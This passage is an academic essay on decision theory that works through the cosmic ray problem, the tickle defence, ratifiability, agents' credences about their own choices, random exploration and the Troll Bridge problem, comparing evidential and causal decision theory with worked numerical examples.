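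P(ray | intends $100) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)).

If p and q are both one in a million, intending to take the $100 is worth −$400, as taking it was before, and intending to take the $1 is worth almost exactly $1. A follower of EDT who ranks attempts will therefore refuse the $100, and the threshold for refusing is still about 9.1 in a million. Ranking attempts instead of movements no longer helps, because the ray has already had its effect by the time Eve has an intention.

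She could try to repeat shminux's move by ranking the conclusions of her deliberation. If she concludes in favour of the $100, a ray has a chance p of changing her mind, leaving her with $1 and the bill. Concluding in favour of the $100 is therefore worth 100 − 1,099p, and concluding in favour of the $1 is worth 1 − 901p. The puzzle disappears again, but her options are now events that come before her decisions. Philosophers such as Hedden, who think people choose between decisions, would have to give up that view for agents whose decisions rays can reverse.

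It is also less clear in this case how Eve would learn that a ray had struck. On shminux's reading, she notices a mismatch between what she meant to do and what she did. Here she means to take the $100 and takes it, so nothing seems wrong. If she never learns about the ray, she never pays for a check-up, and taking the $100 is worth $100. She would face the bill only if she could detect the ray some other way, perhaps with a scanner or a record of the conclusion she reached before it struck.

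Eve might instead infer a ray from having taken the $100, because she believes she never does so in good health. But then taking the $100 would send her to hospital whether or not a ray had struck. The cost of the check-up would be an effect of taking the money, so a follower of CDT with the same beliefs would also refuse the $100. EDT and CDT therefore differ here only if Eve can detect a ray without relying on her choice.

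### Before deliberation starts

A ray could also strike before Eve starts to deliberate and alter one of her beliefs. Suppose it garbles her memory of past choices. She normally remembers that she almost always takes the $1, and following EDT, she takes it again. After the ray, she thinks she is equally likely to take either sum. Given this belief, EDT recommends the $100, so she intends to take it and does. The error is in the belief she started from, not in her reasoning or her hand.

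If a ray of this kind reverses what she would otherwise have decided, the formula above again gives P(ray | intends $100). The table compares the three cases when p and q are each one in a million.

| Where the ray strikes | P(ray given that she intends $100) | Value of intending $100 | Value of intending $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from intention to hand | one in a million | just under $100 | just under $1 |
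| Formation of the intention | 50% | −$400 | just under $1 |
| Beliefs before deliberation | 50% | −$400 | just under $1 |

Ranking conclusions doesn't help when the ray has altered a belief. If the ray has garbled Eve's memory, it causes her to conclude in favour of the $100, so her conclusion is as much a sign of a ray as her intention is. Moving the options further back than the conclusion would mean treating her beliefs as something she chooses.

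As in the smoking lesion problem, Eve's choice and the harm have a common cause. Intending to take the $1 is evidence that her brain is healthy, but it doesn't protect her brain. Eve worries about this evidence only if she is healthy. If a ray has garbled her memory, she thinks taking the $100 carries almost no risk, so she takes it and then receives the bill.

Eve might avoid this problem by inspecting her own beliefs. If she could tell that her memory was intact, she would know that no ray of this kind had struck, and an intention to take the $100 would no longer be evidence of one. But the solution would then depend on her knowledge of her own mind as well as on ranking attempts.

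### Which ray the authors had in mind

An earlier version of the problem suggests that the ray affects the agent's thinking. The artificial agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe would pay to have itself reset because cosmic rays have "compromised" it. Resetting a program makes sense if its memory or reasoning may be damaged, but it would be an odd response to a single command that went astray on its way to a motor. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which fears that a ray has driven it insane, fits the same interpretation.

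The later version, with the hospital check-up, is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a ray that strikes Eve's brain, but the brain also sends the signals that move her hand. A person might sensibly see a doctor after reaching for one note and taking another. shminux's reading of the wording is therefore fair, although it leaves out the rays that cause the most trouble for EDT.

Suppose Eve doesn't know where a ray would strike, and let f be the fraction of rays that strike before she has formed an intention. Under an evidential theory that ranks attempts, when p is small, she should refuse the $100 if q is below about 9.1 × f × p. If one ray in ten strikes early and p is one in a million, the threshold is about 0.9 in a million. Ranking attempts then shrinks the range of beliefs that lead her to refuse the $100 to a tenth of its size, but doesn't eliminate it.

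## What changes when the agent knows her own intention

Ranking attempts helps Eve if the ray strikes after she has formed an intention and before her hand moves, but not if it strikes before she has formed one. Some defenders of EDT instead keep movements as the options and add the agent's motive or decision to what she knows when she compares them. They developed this approach for the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem. In the cosmic ray problem, it helps with the early rays but not the late ones.

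### The smoking lesion problem in numbers

The smoking lesion problem resembles a real hypothesis. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to consider that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, so that smoking itself did no harm. Fisher was wrong, but Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* uses his hypothesis in a numerical version of the problem. A smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad variant of the gene. People with the bad variant have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with the good variant, the chances are 50% and 1%. Among people with the same variant, smoking and cancer are independent.

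By Bayes' rule, her chance of cancer is 9.3% if she continues smoking and 2.5% if she quits. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth 100 to her if she smokes and 95 if she quits, and that having cancer is worth 1 if she smokes and 0 if she quits. The expected value is then 90.8 for continuing and 92.6 for quitting, so she should quit according to the simple form of EDT. But if she knew which variant she had, she would prefer to continue either way, by 4.2 with the bad variant and by 4.96 with the good one.

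### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that a rational agent who knows her own beliefs and desires would not be in this position. In his view, the gene makes a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking seem the best choice. If she knows she has them, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence that she has the gene.

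This defence is named after an imagined tickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, places it in the agent's little finger and supposes that it occurs exactly when the predictor in Newcomb's problem has put the million in the box. An agent who feels the tickle learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. Most people get no such signal, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.

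*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) states the argument in symbols. Let G mean that the agent has the bad variant, T that she has a certain motive, A that she smokes, and S that she gets cancer.

1. The gene affects smoking only through the motive, so P(A | T, G) = P(A | T, not G).
2. It follows that P(G | T, A) = P(G | T). For someone who knows her motive, smoking is no further evidence of the gene.
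3. Smoking is linked to cancer only through the gene, so P(S | T, A) = P(S | T).

Philosophers say that T screens off the act from the cancer. Suppose, for example, that the motive is a craving, which 90% of people with the bad variant and 10% of people with the good variant have, and that 95% of people with the craving smoke and 45% of people without it do, whichever variant they have. These figures reproduce Jeffrey's smoking rates of 90% for people with the bad variant and 50% for people with the good one.

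| What she knows about her craving | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she quits | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3% | 2.5% | quitting |
| She has it | 16.1% | 16.1% | smoking |
| She does not have it | 1.9% | 1.9% | smoking |

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices depend on more than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger answers that any decision theory is hard for imperfect people to follow, and that a fair comparison of EDT and CDT should use the best version of each.

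Lewis's second group matters more here. Suppose the gene also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, whatever they had decided. Step 1 would then be false. Finding a lit cigarette in her hand would still be bad news for someone who knew that she had no craving and had decided to quit.

### Eve knows what she intends

In the cosmic ray problem, the ray can act in just this way. Suppose it strikes on the path from intention to hand, and Eve knows that she intends to take the $1. Then

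P(ray | intends $1, takes $100) = 1 and P(ray | intends $1, takes $1) = 0.

Taking the $100 is now worth −$900 and taking the $1 is worth $1, so EDT recommends the $1. Eve's knowledge that she intends to take the $1 makes taking the $100 stronger evidence of a ray, whereas the smoker's knowledge of her craving made smoking no evidence at all. If Eve had thought herself equally likely to settle on either sum, taking the $100 would have been almost no evidence of a ray, and EDT would have recommended it.

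The two problems differ in their causal structure. The gene influences the smoker's motive, which in turn influences the act, whereas the ray and Eve's intention are separate causes of her movement. Someone who knows an effect and one of its two causes can often infer the other cause. For example, anyone who knows which button the woman in the lift meant to press and which one she pressed knows whether she slipped.

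Eells would have Eve consult her beliefs and desires, which she can know before she settles on a sum. But if she also knows that she follows EDT, she can use them to work out which sum she will settle on. If that is the $1, she is back in the same position.

The defence works better if the ray strikes earlier and garbles Eve's memory of past choices, because she can then detect the damage by inspecting her beliefs, and EDT recommends the $100. If the ray strikes between her beliefs and her intention, she needs to consider her decision as well as her beliefs.

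### Ratifiable decisions

Jeffrey made decisions part of the theory in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). His advice, as Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes it, was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an option. On that supposition, she compares performing it with performing each alternative. The option is ratifiable if performing it is at least as good as performing any of the others. With I for the final decision and A for the executed action, option a is ratifiable if

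E[U | I = a, A = a] ≥ E[U | I = a, A = b] for every alternative b.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision with 99% accuracy, and that any later slip in carrying it out is an accident unrelated to the forecast. Given the decision, the agent's movement then provides no further evidence about the contents of the opaque box.

| Final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
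|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Someone who has decided on one box would do $1,000 better if her hand slipped and she took both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on both boxes would lose $1,000 by taking only one. The simple form of EDT compares $990,000 with $11,000, but these values differ in both the decision and the movement. Ratifiability compares values only within a row, where the decision is the same.

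The comparison requires that slips be possible. If the agent could never take both boxes after deciding to take only one, the probability of that combination would be zero, and she could not condition on it. Rabinowicz (1985) points out in *Om ratifikationismen* ("On ratificationism") that the decision would then be neither ratifiable nor unratifiable.

In Jeffrey's examples of slips, a stroke might stop a prisoner from confessing as he had decided to, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make him confess after he had decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because a decision the agent later changes was not final. Rabinowicz doubts that an agent could decide on any option and slip into any other. He asks whether he could really make a final decision to stay at home this evening and then, without changing his mind, slip and go to the cinema instead. It is easy to imagine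 reaching for the wrong banknote, but an evening at the cinema takes a long series of deliberate steps.

### Two ratifiable options for Eve

Eve's problem has the slips that ratifiability requires. If the ray strikes on the path to her hand and nothing else can make her slip, the values are as follows.

| Final decision | Value of taking the $1 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | −$900 |
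| $100 | −$999 | $100 |

Whichever sum Eve has decided on, taking the other would mean that a ray had struck. Both options are therefore ratifiable. Rabinowicz reads Jeffrey as holding that a choice is correct if and only if it is ratifiable. On that reading, Eve would be as rational to decide on the $1 as on the $100.

A further rule could select the $100, but it would have to compare the two decisions. Suppose Eve instead takes the ratifiable option with the highest value under ordinary EDT. If a ray and a decision for the $100 each have a probability of one in a million, taking the $100 is still worth −$400 by that measure, so she takes the $1. By contrast, carrying out a decision for the $100 is worth $100, and carrying out a decision for the $1 is worth $1. The small chance of a ray hardly changes these figures. But a rule that compares decisions would have given Eve the right answer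 without any test of ratifiability.

Ordinary clumsiness can also remove the tie. Let p be the chance of a ray and e the chance that Eve picks up the wrong note through clumsiness, which does her no harm. If she has decided on the $1 and finds that she has taken the $100, the chance that a ray is responsible is about p/(p + e). Taking the $100 is then worth 100 − 1,000 × p/(p + e), which is more than $1 if e is above about 9.1 times p. Kieras and Meyer's simulated person pressed the wrong key 1.4% of the time. If Eve were that clumsy and rays struck once in a million choices, a slip to the $100 would be worth about $99.93, so the $1 would no longer be ratifiable. The original argument against EDT would also fail, because the $100 in her hand would probably be the result of a harmless slip. Critics of EDT therefore need to assume that nearly all her slips come from rays.

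Ratifiability also works when the ray strikes early and changes Eve's decision, as long as a harmless slip remains possible. All the evidence about the ray then comes from her decision. With the same one-in-a-million figures, if she decides on the $100, there is a 50% chance that a ray has struck, so taking the $100 is worth −$400 and taking the $1 is worth −$499. If she decides on the $1, taking the $100 is worth about $100 and taking the $1 about $1. Taking the $100 is better after either decision, so only the $100 is ratifiable. An evidential theory that ranked attempts would recommend the $1, because it would value the attempt to take the $100 at −$400 and the attempt to take the $1 at about $1.

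### Slips that carry news

Jeffrey's favourite example was a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Under the simple form of EDT, each prisoner should stay silent, because his silence is a sign that the other will be silent too. Under ratifiability, he should confess. If he has decided to confess, the other has almost certainly decided the same, so he can expect four years if he does confess and ten if he stays silent instead. If he has decided to stay silent, he can expect one year if he does so and freedom if he confesses instead.

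The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the slips may be correlated. If the prisoners are so alike, whatever stops one from confessing as he had decided may also stop the other. A prisoner who has decided to confess but finds himself silent would then expect the other to be silent too. Whatever he had decided, he would expect one year if he stayed silent and four if he confessed, so staying silent would be ratifiable and confessing would not.

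Newcomb's problem changes in the same way if the predictor foresees the agent's movements, including slips, with 99% accuracy. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, whichever she decided to do, and ratifiability agrees with the simple form of EDT. The cosmic ray problem already has this feature, because the ray that causes the slip is also what Eve hopes to avoid.

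Sobel finds van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma implausible, because two prisoners are unlikely to have strokes at the same moment. He offers another case, in which a slip is naturally a sign of something good. You are in a cinema and nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. But whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes the word "popcorn" too quickly for you to notice it consciously. You consider yourself highly suggestible, and you are nearly sure you will go to the counter only if the signal makes you.

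Suppose getting popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip is worth −10, missing popcorn that was there is worth −5, and staying in your seat when there is none is worth 0. If the chance of popcorn is 1%, going is worth −9.8 and staying is worth −0.05, so under CDT you should stay. Now suppose going would raise the chance of popcorn to 95%.

| Final decision | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
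| Go | 9 | −4.75 |
| Stay | 9 | about 0 |

If you had decided to go, only an accident such as a stroke could keep you in your seat, and that would not be evidence about whether there is popcorn. If you had decided to stay but found yourself walking to the counter, you would conclude that the signal had caused this. Going is therefore the only ratifiable option, although you are almost certain that there is no popcorn.

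Sobel also uses the case against Eells. Going looks better at first, so you become more confident that you will go, and this makes you more confident that there is popcorn. Even if your act eventually stops being evidence, you will by then be nearly sure that there is popcorn. This assumes that you think the signal is causing your growing inclination to go. If you recognised that the inclination came from your own calculation, it would be no evidence of popcorn, and you would stay in your seat. Sobel's case is therefore a stronger objection to ratifiability than to a version of the tickle defence in which the agent knows where her inclinations come from.

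### Ratifiability without slips

The trouble with slips has led several philosophers to define ratifiability without them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, has the agent suppose that she performs an act, and use that supposition only to revise her beliefs about states of the world that her acts can't influence. She then compares all her acts using the revised beliefs. If K stands for such a state, the value of act b on the supposition that she performs a is

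U(b | a) = Σ P(K | A = a) × V(b, K),

where V(b, K) is the value of doing b in state K and the sum runs over all the states. Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative b. Nothing here requires her to decide on one act and perform another.

Let the states be "a ray has struck" and "no ray has struck", and assume again that a ray strike and a decision to take the $100 each have a probability of one in a million. If Eve supposes that she takes the $1, a ray strike is very unlikely, so the $100 is worth about $100 and the $1 about $1. If she supposes that she takes the $100, the chance of a ray strike is 50%, so the $100 is worth −$400 and the $1 is worth −$499. The $100 is better by $99 in both cases, so taking it is the only ratifiable act under this definition.

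The answer comes from the causal assumption that Eve's choice does not affect the ray. Jeffrey had hoped to do without such assumptions. Skyrms accepts that identifying the states requires causal judgement, and adds that once an agent has identified them, she can find the best act more simply by using her present credences about them, as CDT does. Skyrms therefore thinks ratifiability matters less as a repair to EDT than as a way to study stable decisions.

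According to Skyrms, William Harper's definition is equivalent to this one if the counterfactuals it uses have reasonable truth conditions. These counterfactuals are claims about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Rabinowicz later called the same notion "stability", and Hyun Song Shin gave an explicit account of the counterfactuals for games.

Rabinowicz had already argued that a ratifiable act can be the wrong one even when decisions screen off movements perfectly. In his example, two travellers who think alike want to meet but can't communicate. Each can go left, straight on or right. They will meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The left road is the most comfortable, and the straight road has a toll.

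| First traveller | Other goes left | Other goes straight | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the past they have usually both gone left. Suppose the first traveller thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will go left, a 10% chance of straight on and a 20% chance of right. Going right is then worth 0.7, going left 0.3 and going straight −0.4, so CDT recommends going right. But he also thinks that, whatever he decides, the other will very probably decide the same. If he decides to go right, he will expect the other to go right too and will wish he were going left. If he decides to go left, he will wish he were going right. Going straight on is the only ratifiable choice. Skyrms's definition gives the same answer if the travellers' acts are as closely correlated as their decisions.

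Before he chooses, the first traveller believes that the other is going left and that nothing he does can change this. He also knows that if he decided to go right, he would become convinced that the other was going right. Rabinowicz says that this later belief would be justified but that the traveller now thinks it false, and asks why he should base his choice on it. One reply is that two travellers who follow CDT will both go right and miss each other. Rabinowicz answers that ratifiability has the same defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who follow it both confess and serve four years instead of one. Rabinowicz admits that neither argument is conclusive.

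### Jeffrey's later doubts

Jeffrey soon lost confidence in ratifiability. Sobel reports that Jeffrey endorsed it in 1981 but had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the second edition. In its preface, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability gave the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases, but "alas! not all". Later, in *Decision*, he wrote that it had failed in certain cases and questioned whether Newcomb's problem was a decision problem at all.

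One of his reasons is that the problem may supply too much information. Suppose that 99% of people who take one box find the million, that 1% of people who take both find it, and that 99% of people who face a full box take only that box. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the agent will take one box as

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1.

She must think herself equally likely to do either, and she can't lean towards one choice without giving up at least one of the three figures. In an ordinary decision, the chance of each result given each act stays fixed while she makes up her mind. Most versions of the problem give only the first two figures, and this argument doesn't work against them. Jeffrey's broader complaint is that some hidden state must control both her choice and the prediction, so she is discovering a choice rather than making one. He compared the problem to M. C. Escher's picture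 of an endless staircase, whose steps make sense individually but not together.

Taking the $100 fails Jeffrey's test of what stays fixed, because the chance of a ray given that Eve takes it falls from 100% to almost nothing as she becomes more confident that she will settle on the $100. Intending the $100 passes if rays strike only on the path to her hand, because the chance of a ray given that intention is then p throughout. By this standard, Eve faces a genuine decision about what to intend, but not about which note ends up in her hand.

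### Deliberation and the fading correlation

Eells and Jeffrey both assumed, without showing how, that a correlation between act and state disappears by the end of deliberation. Skyrms modelled the process in the early 1980s. In his model, the agent in Newcomb's problem becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher value under EDT. As she approaches certainty about either act, the difference between the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both shrinks towards zero.

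With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher value as long as this gap is above 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). An agent who starts out undecided moves towards one-boxing, and the gap shrinks as she does. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal value and she stops. She is then almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

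Huttegger asks why the agent should stop deliberating just because the two acts look equally good. As long as her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about her own inclinations. In his model, the gap between the probabilities that the box is full given each act keeps shrinking as she deliberates, whatever she currently expects to do. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher value, and she becomes certain that she will do so. This holds for a broad class of models, so EDT and CDT can agree on Newcomb's problem.

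The agreement doesn't extend to every problem. Khan applies Huttegger's method to a case called Death in Damascus. Death reliably predicts whether Tereza will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for her in the city he predicts. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1. As soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Some causal theorists recommend fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Khan finds that the result of evidential deliberation depends on exactly how the correlation fades, and that making it match the causal answer requires questionable assumptions. In Newcomb's problem, these details don't affect the final choice.

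Huttegger also requires that the agent act with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her values and the decision rule she accepts. An agent doesn't meet this condition if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she can discover by reflection, and she may still take one box. Eve doesn't meet it either, because a ray can determine what she takes.

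The surer she becomes that she will settle on the $1, the more strongly taking the $100 suggests a ray. Thinking longer about which note she will take therefore strengthens the correlation that Huttegger's agent removes by deliberating. If rays strike only on the path to her hand, her intention can still meet the condition, and deliberating about what to intend leads her to the $100 wherever she starts.

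## Actions the agent is sure she will not choose

Deliberating about what to intend leads Eve to the $100 only if she has some credence that she will intend to take it. If she is certain that she will intend to take the $1, applying EDT still requires dividing by zero.

The conditional probability P(X | Y) is the number c for which P(X and Y) = c × P(Y). When P(Y) is zero, so is P(X and Y), and every c satisfies the equation. So if Eve is sure she will not intend to take the $100, she could conclude that intending to take it would make her richer, or that it would certainly put her in hospital, without contradicting any of her other credences.

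Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an agent's credence that she will take an action and come to harm is wrong by one in a million. If she takes the action half the time, her estimate of the chance of harm given the action is wrong by only two in a million. If she takes it once in 100,000 choices, the same error makes that estimate wrong by ten percentage points. When the harm costs $1,000, this changes the action's expected value by $100, enough to reverse a choice between $100 and $1. She is slow to correct the error from experience, because she takes the action only about ten times in a million choices.

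This fault differs from the one in the original cosmic ray problem, where Eve's estimate of the chance of a ray given that she takes the $100 was accurate but still misled her. Here the estimate may be wrong.

Programs that reason about their own code can have this fault. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, including claims about what a program will output. If an agent that relies on a logical inductor is sure it won't take an action, a wild guess about the results can go uncorrected forever, because the agent never takes the action to test it. The researcher Jessica Taylor had logical inductors in mind in the comment on *Decisions are not about changing the world* that compared trouble with very rare events to the cosmic ray problem.

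### Having no credences about one's options

Perhaps Eve should not have a credence about her own choice. Spohn (1977) argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. Such probabilities make no difference to her decision, because she will choose the act she likes best however probable it is. Spohn takes a remark like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter" to mean that a situation in which shorts would be the best choice is unlikely to arise.

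The main argument is about betting. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.8 should pay up to $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, so we can infer her credence from the highest price she will pay. Suppose there are no rays to worry about, and Eve can pay $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if she takes the $100.

| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $100 | $101 | $100 |
| Takes the $1 | −$8 | $1 |

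She should buy the ticket at any price below $10 and take the $100. If she is instead offered a ticket on the $1 that costs $800 and pays $1,000, she buys it and takes the $1, which leaves her with $201. If that ticket costs $80 and pays $100, the same plan would leave her with only $21, so she refuses it and takes the $100. The odds are the same in both offers, so her answers can't measure a credence. As Spohn says, they depend on how much she stands to gain.

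Levi (2007) takes the argument further in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. If the highest price Eve would pay did measure her credence, she would be certain that she would take the $100. But Levi holds that an agent can deliberate only about acts she regards as serious possibilities, so taking the $1 would no longer be one of her options. In general, the only options left would be those that a theory of rational choice already approves, so the theory would have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks an agent can have credences about her options without contradicting herself, but she can't use them to calculate expected values, so they have no function in deliberation.

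If an agent may not have a credence about her choice, she may not have one about anything correlated with it either. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. If her credence that the box is full is 0.6, her credence x that she will take one box must satisfy 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.6, so x is about 0.602. She therefore may not have a credence about the box. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and so can't show a conflict between CDT and the standard theory of expected utility.

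Spohn and Levi both assume that the agent does whatever she chooses. Spohn requires acts to be under her complete control within the model. Walking across town can count as an act if the model ignores everything that might stop her on the way. Rabinowicz objected to Levi that someone who doubts whether she will perform an act may be wary of betting on it, and Levi replied that his example leaves no room for such doubts. So if a ray can redirect Eve's hand, the argument applies to her intention, not to her movement. She may still have a credence about which note she will end up holding, given what she intends.

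One can give up credences about options without giving up EDT. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes Frank Ramsey, who thought that a person could have a degree of belief in a result given an act without any definite degree of belief in the act. On this view, conditional probabilities are basic, and the ratio formula is only a way to calculate them when the unconditional probabilities are available. Eve can then directly assign probability p to a ray given that she intends to take the $100, even if she is sure that she won't intend to take it.

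That is enough if rays strike only between her decision and her hand. If they can change the decision itself, the probability she needs depends on her credence about what she would otherwise have decided, and she has just given up that credence.

### Joyce and Hájek in reply

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, objects in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. A ticket that changes what Eve will do is a poor way to find out what she expected to do, but this only makes her credence hard to measure and doesn't make it incoherent. Rabinowicz similarly concludes that credences and betting rates are less closely linked than they first appear.

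Joyce agrees that being likely to do something is no reason to do it. But he thinks credences about one's own decisions are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action. As an option looks better to the agent, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Believing something because one likes it is usually wishful thinking, but this belief makes itself true, so the agent has evidence for it as soon as she holds it. Joyce later inferred that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

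This would allow Eve to disregard a long record of taking the $1. However, Joyce restricts the permission to acts that the agent sees as depending on her decision alone. Taking the $100 doesn't qualify when a ray can also cause it, but intending to take it does, provided that rays can't alter her decision. Joyce also doesn't require Eve to disregard her record, and if she continues to rely on it, she is still certain that she will intend to take the $1.

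Hájek attacks the Spohn–Levi thesis more broadly in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that if it were true, people would have gaps in their credences whenever they deliberated, and that these gaps would undermine much of probability theory, including the ratio formula for conditional probability. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss several of his examples. In one, Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Without a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have credences about his choice when he could not, since he knows his own inclinations better than they do.

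Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are familiar. Suppose a detective is 75% confident that the butler did it, then finds new evidence and stops to think it over. Until she finishes, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and no other figure is available yet. A deliberating agent is likewise still making up her mind. Liu and Price also argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely verbal, because Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief about what one will do, whereas Ramsey would have kept intentions and beliefs separate.

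Both sides of the dispute over wording let the agent have credences about results given each option, but neither provides a way to arrive at a sensible credence for an option she has never taken. A person can often rely on general knowledge, such as what banknotes are worth, but a program that learns only from its own record needs some other source of information.

### Acting at random

Engineers usually address this problem with exploration, which means having the program occasionally take each action at random. No action then has probability zero, and the program gets some experience of them all. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and starts with the false belief that the $10 note is worthless. Without exploration, it might take the $5 note forever. If it takes the $10 note at random once in a thousand rounds, it soon learns its value and starts choosing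 it on purpose.

Designers of agents that reason about proofs use a similar device called the chicken rule. If such an agent assigns probability zero to one of its actions, it immediately takes that action. It therefore can't correctly prove that it won't take the $10, and it avoids the circular proof that led Demski and Garrabrant's program to take the $5. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* describes a series of rules between this one and random exploration. For example, an agent might take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold. This keeps its estimates grounded in experience without an outside source of randomness.

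Exploration would even help Eve, since picking up the $100 at random often enough would do the same work as ordinary clumsiness.

But random choice is itself a hidden cause of the action, much like a ray. Let V be the value of taking an action deliberately, W the value of taking it at random, and s the share of occasions on which the agent takes it at random. Then

E[U | action] = s × W + (1 − s) × V.

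If the agent never takes the action deliberately, s = 1 and the expected value is W, so the agent learns nothing about V however much data it collects. This does no harm when V and W are equal, as they are for a banknote. When they differ, the agent is in Eve's original position, where the action is a sign of an unusual cause and the estimate of the action's value reflects what happens when that cause is at work.

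When someone is predicting the agent, the outcome of an action she chooses can easily differ from the outcome of the same action taken through exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent that explores can take an action because it looks best or because its exploration rule requires it, and a predictor may be able to foresee the choice but not the random move. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who tries to imitate the agent.

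Suppose the prison terms are those in Jeffrey's version, the agent normally stays silent, and the imitator can foresee the agent's choices but not its random moves. When the agent confesses at random, the imitator stays silent and the agent goes free. Confessing is then associated with no prison time and silence with one year, so EDT recommends confessing. Once the agent confesses on purpose, the imitator does too, and both serve four years. The agent now stays silent only at random and gets ten years when it does, so returning to silence looks even worse. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* similarly notes that exploration fails in problems with predictors who can't tell when the agent is exploring.

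Exploration can also be fatal. If an agent randomly takes an action that destroys it with probability 1 in 1,000 each round, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten thousand. A more cautious agent would experiment only when it expected the information to be worth the risk. People usually experiment this way, but it doesn't guarantee that every action has a nonzero probability, and exploration was introduced to guarantee that.

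Commenters on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* disagreed about whether exploration belongs in a theory of choice. One called it a hack, and another replied that nearly every method for choosing repeatedly among slot machines depends on it. The answer was that trying a bad machine makes sense when the agent can use what it learns in later rounds. In a choice that the agent faces only once, a random move teaches it nothing useful and only keeps a conditional probability defined.

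### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem designed to make this weakness as damaging as possible. Demski credits the results about it to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put 0.5, and being on the bridge when it explodes 0. In the exploration version, crossing at random counts as a bad reason.

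Take first an agent that learns only from its record. Let e be the chance that it crosses at random in a given round, and q the chance that it crosses on purpose. Then

E[U | crosses] = (q × 1 + e × 0) / (q + e) = q / (q + e).

This is above 0.5 only if q is greater than e. If e is 0.5% and the agent crosses on purpose half the time, crossing is worth about 0.99 and it will keep crossing on purpose. If it never crosses on purpose, every crossing ends in an explosion, crossing is worth 0, and it stays where it is. Both kinds of agent have accurate records. As in the cosmic ray problem, the agent's expectations about itself determine which action looks better, and its choice then confirms them.

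The agent is hard to blame for this, because random trials are a standard way of learning what causes what, and a troll who punishes them could defeat almost any learner. Demski compares the agent to someone who avoids putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time. An agent that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing avoids the problem and keeps crossing forever.

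Demski thinks the real problem arises for agents that can also reason about proofs, because no amount of initial optimism is enough for them. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and is certain of anything it has proved. In each round, it has a small chance of exploring, which means tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the chicken rule if that applies, and if not, it takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Let C be the statement "If the agent crosses in this round, it gets 0."

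1. Suppose that C has a proof, that the agent has found it, and that the agent crosses.
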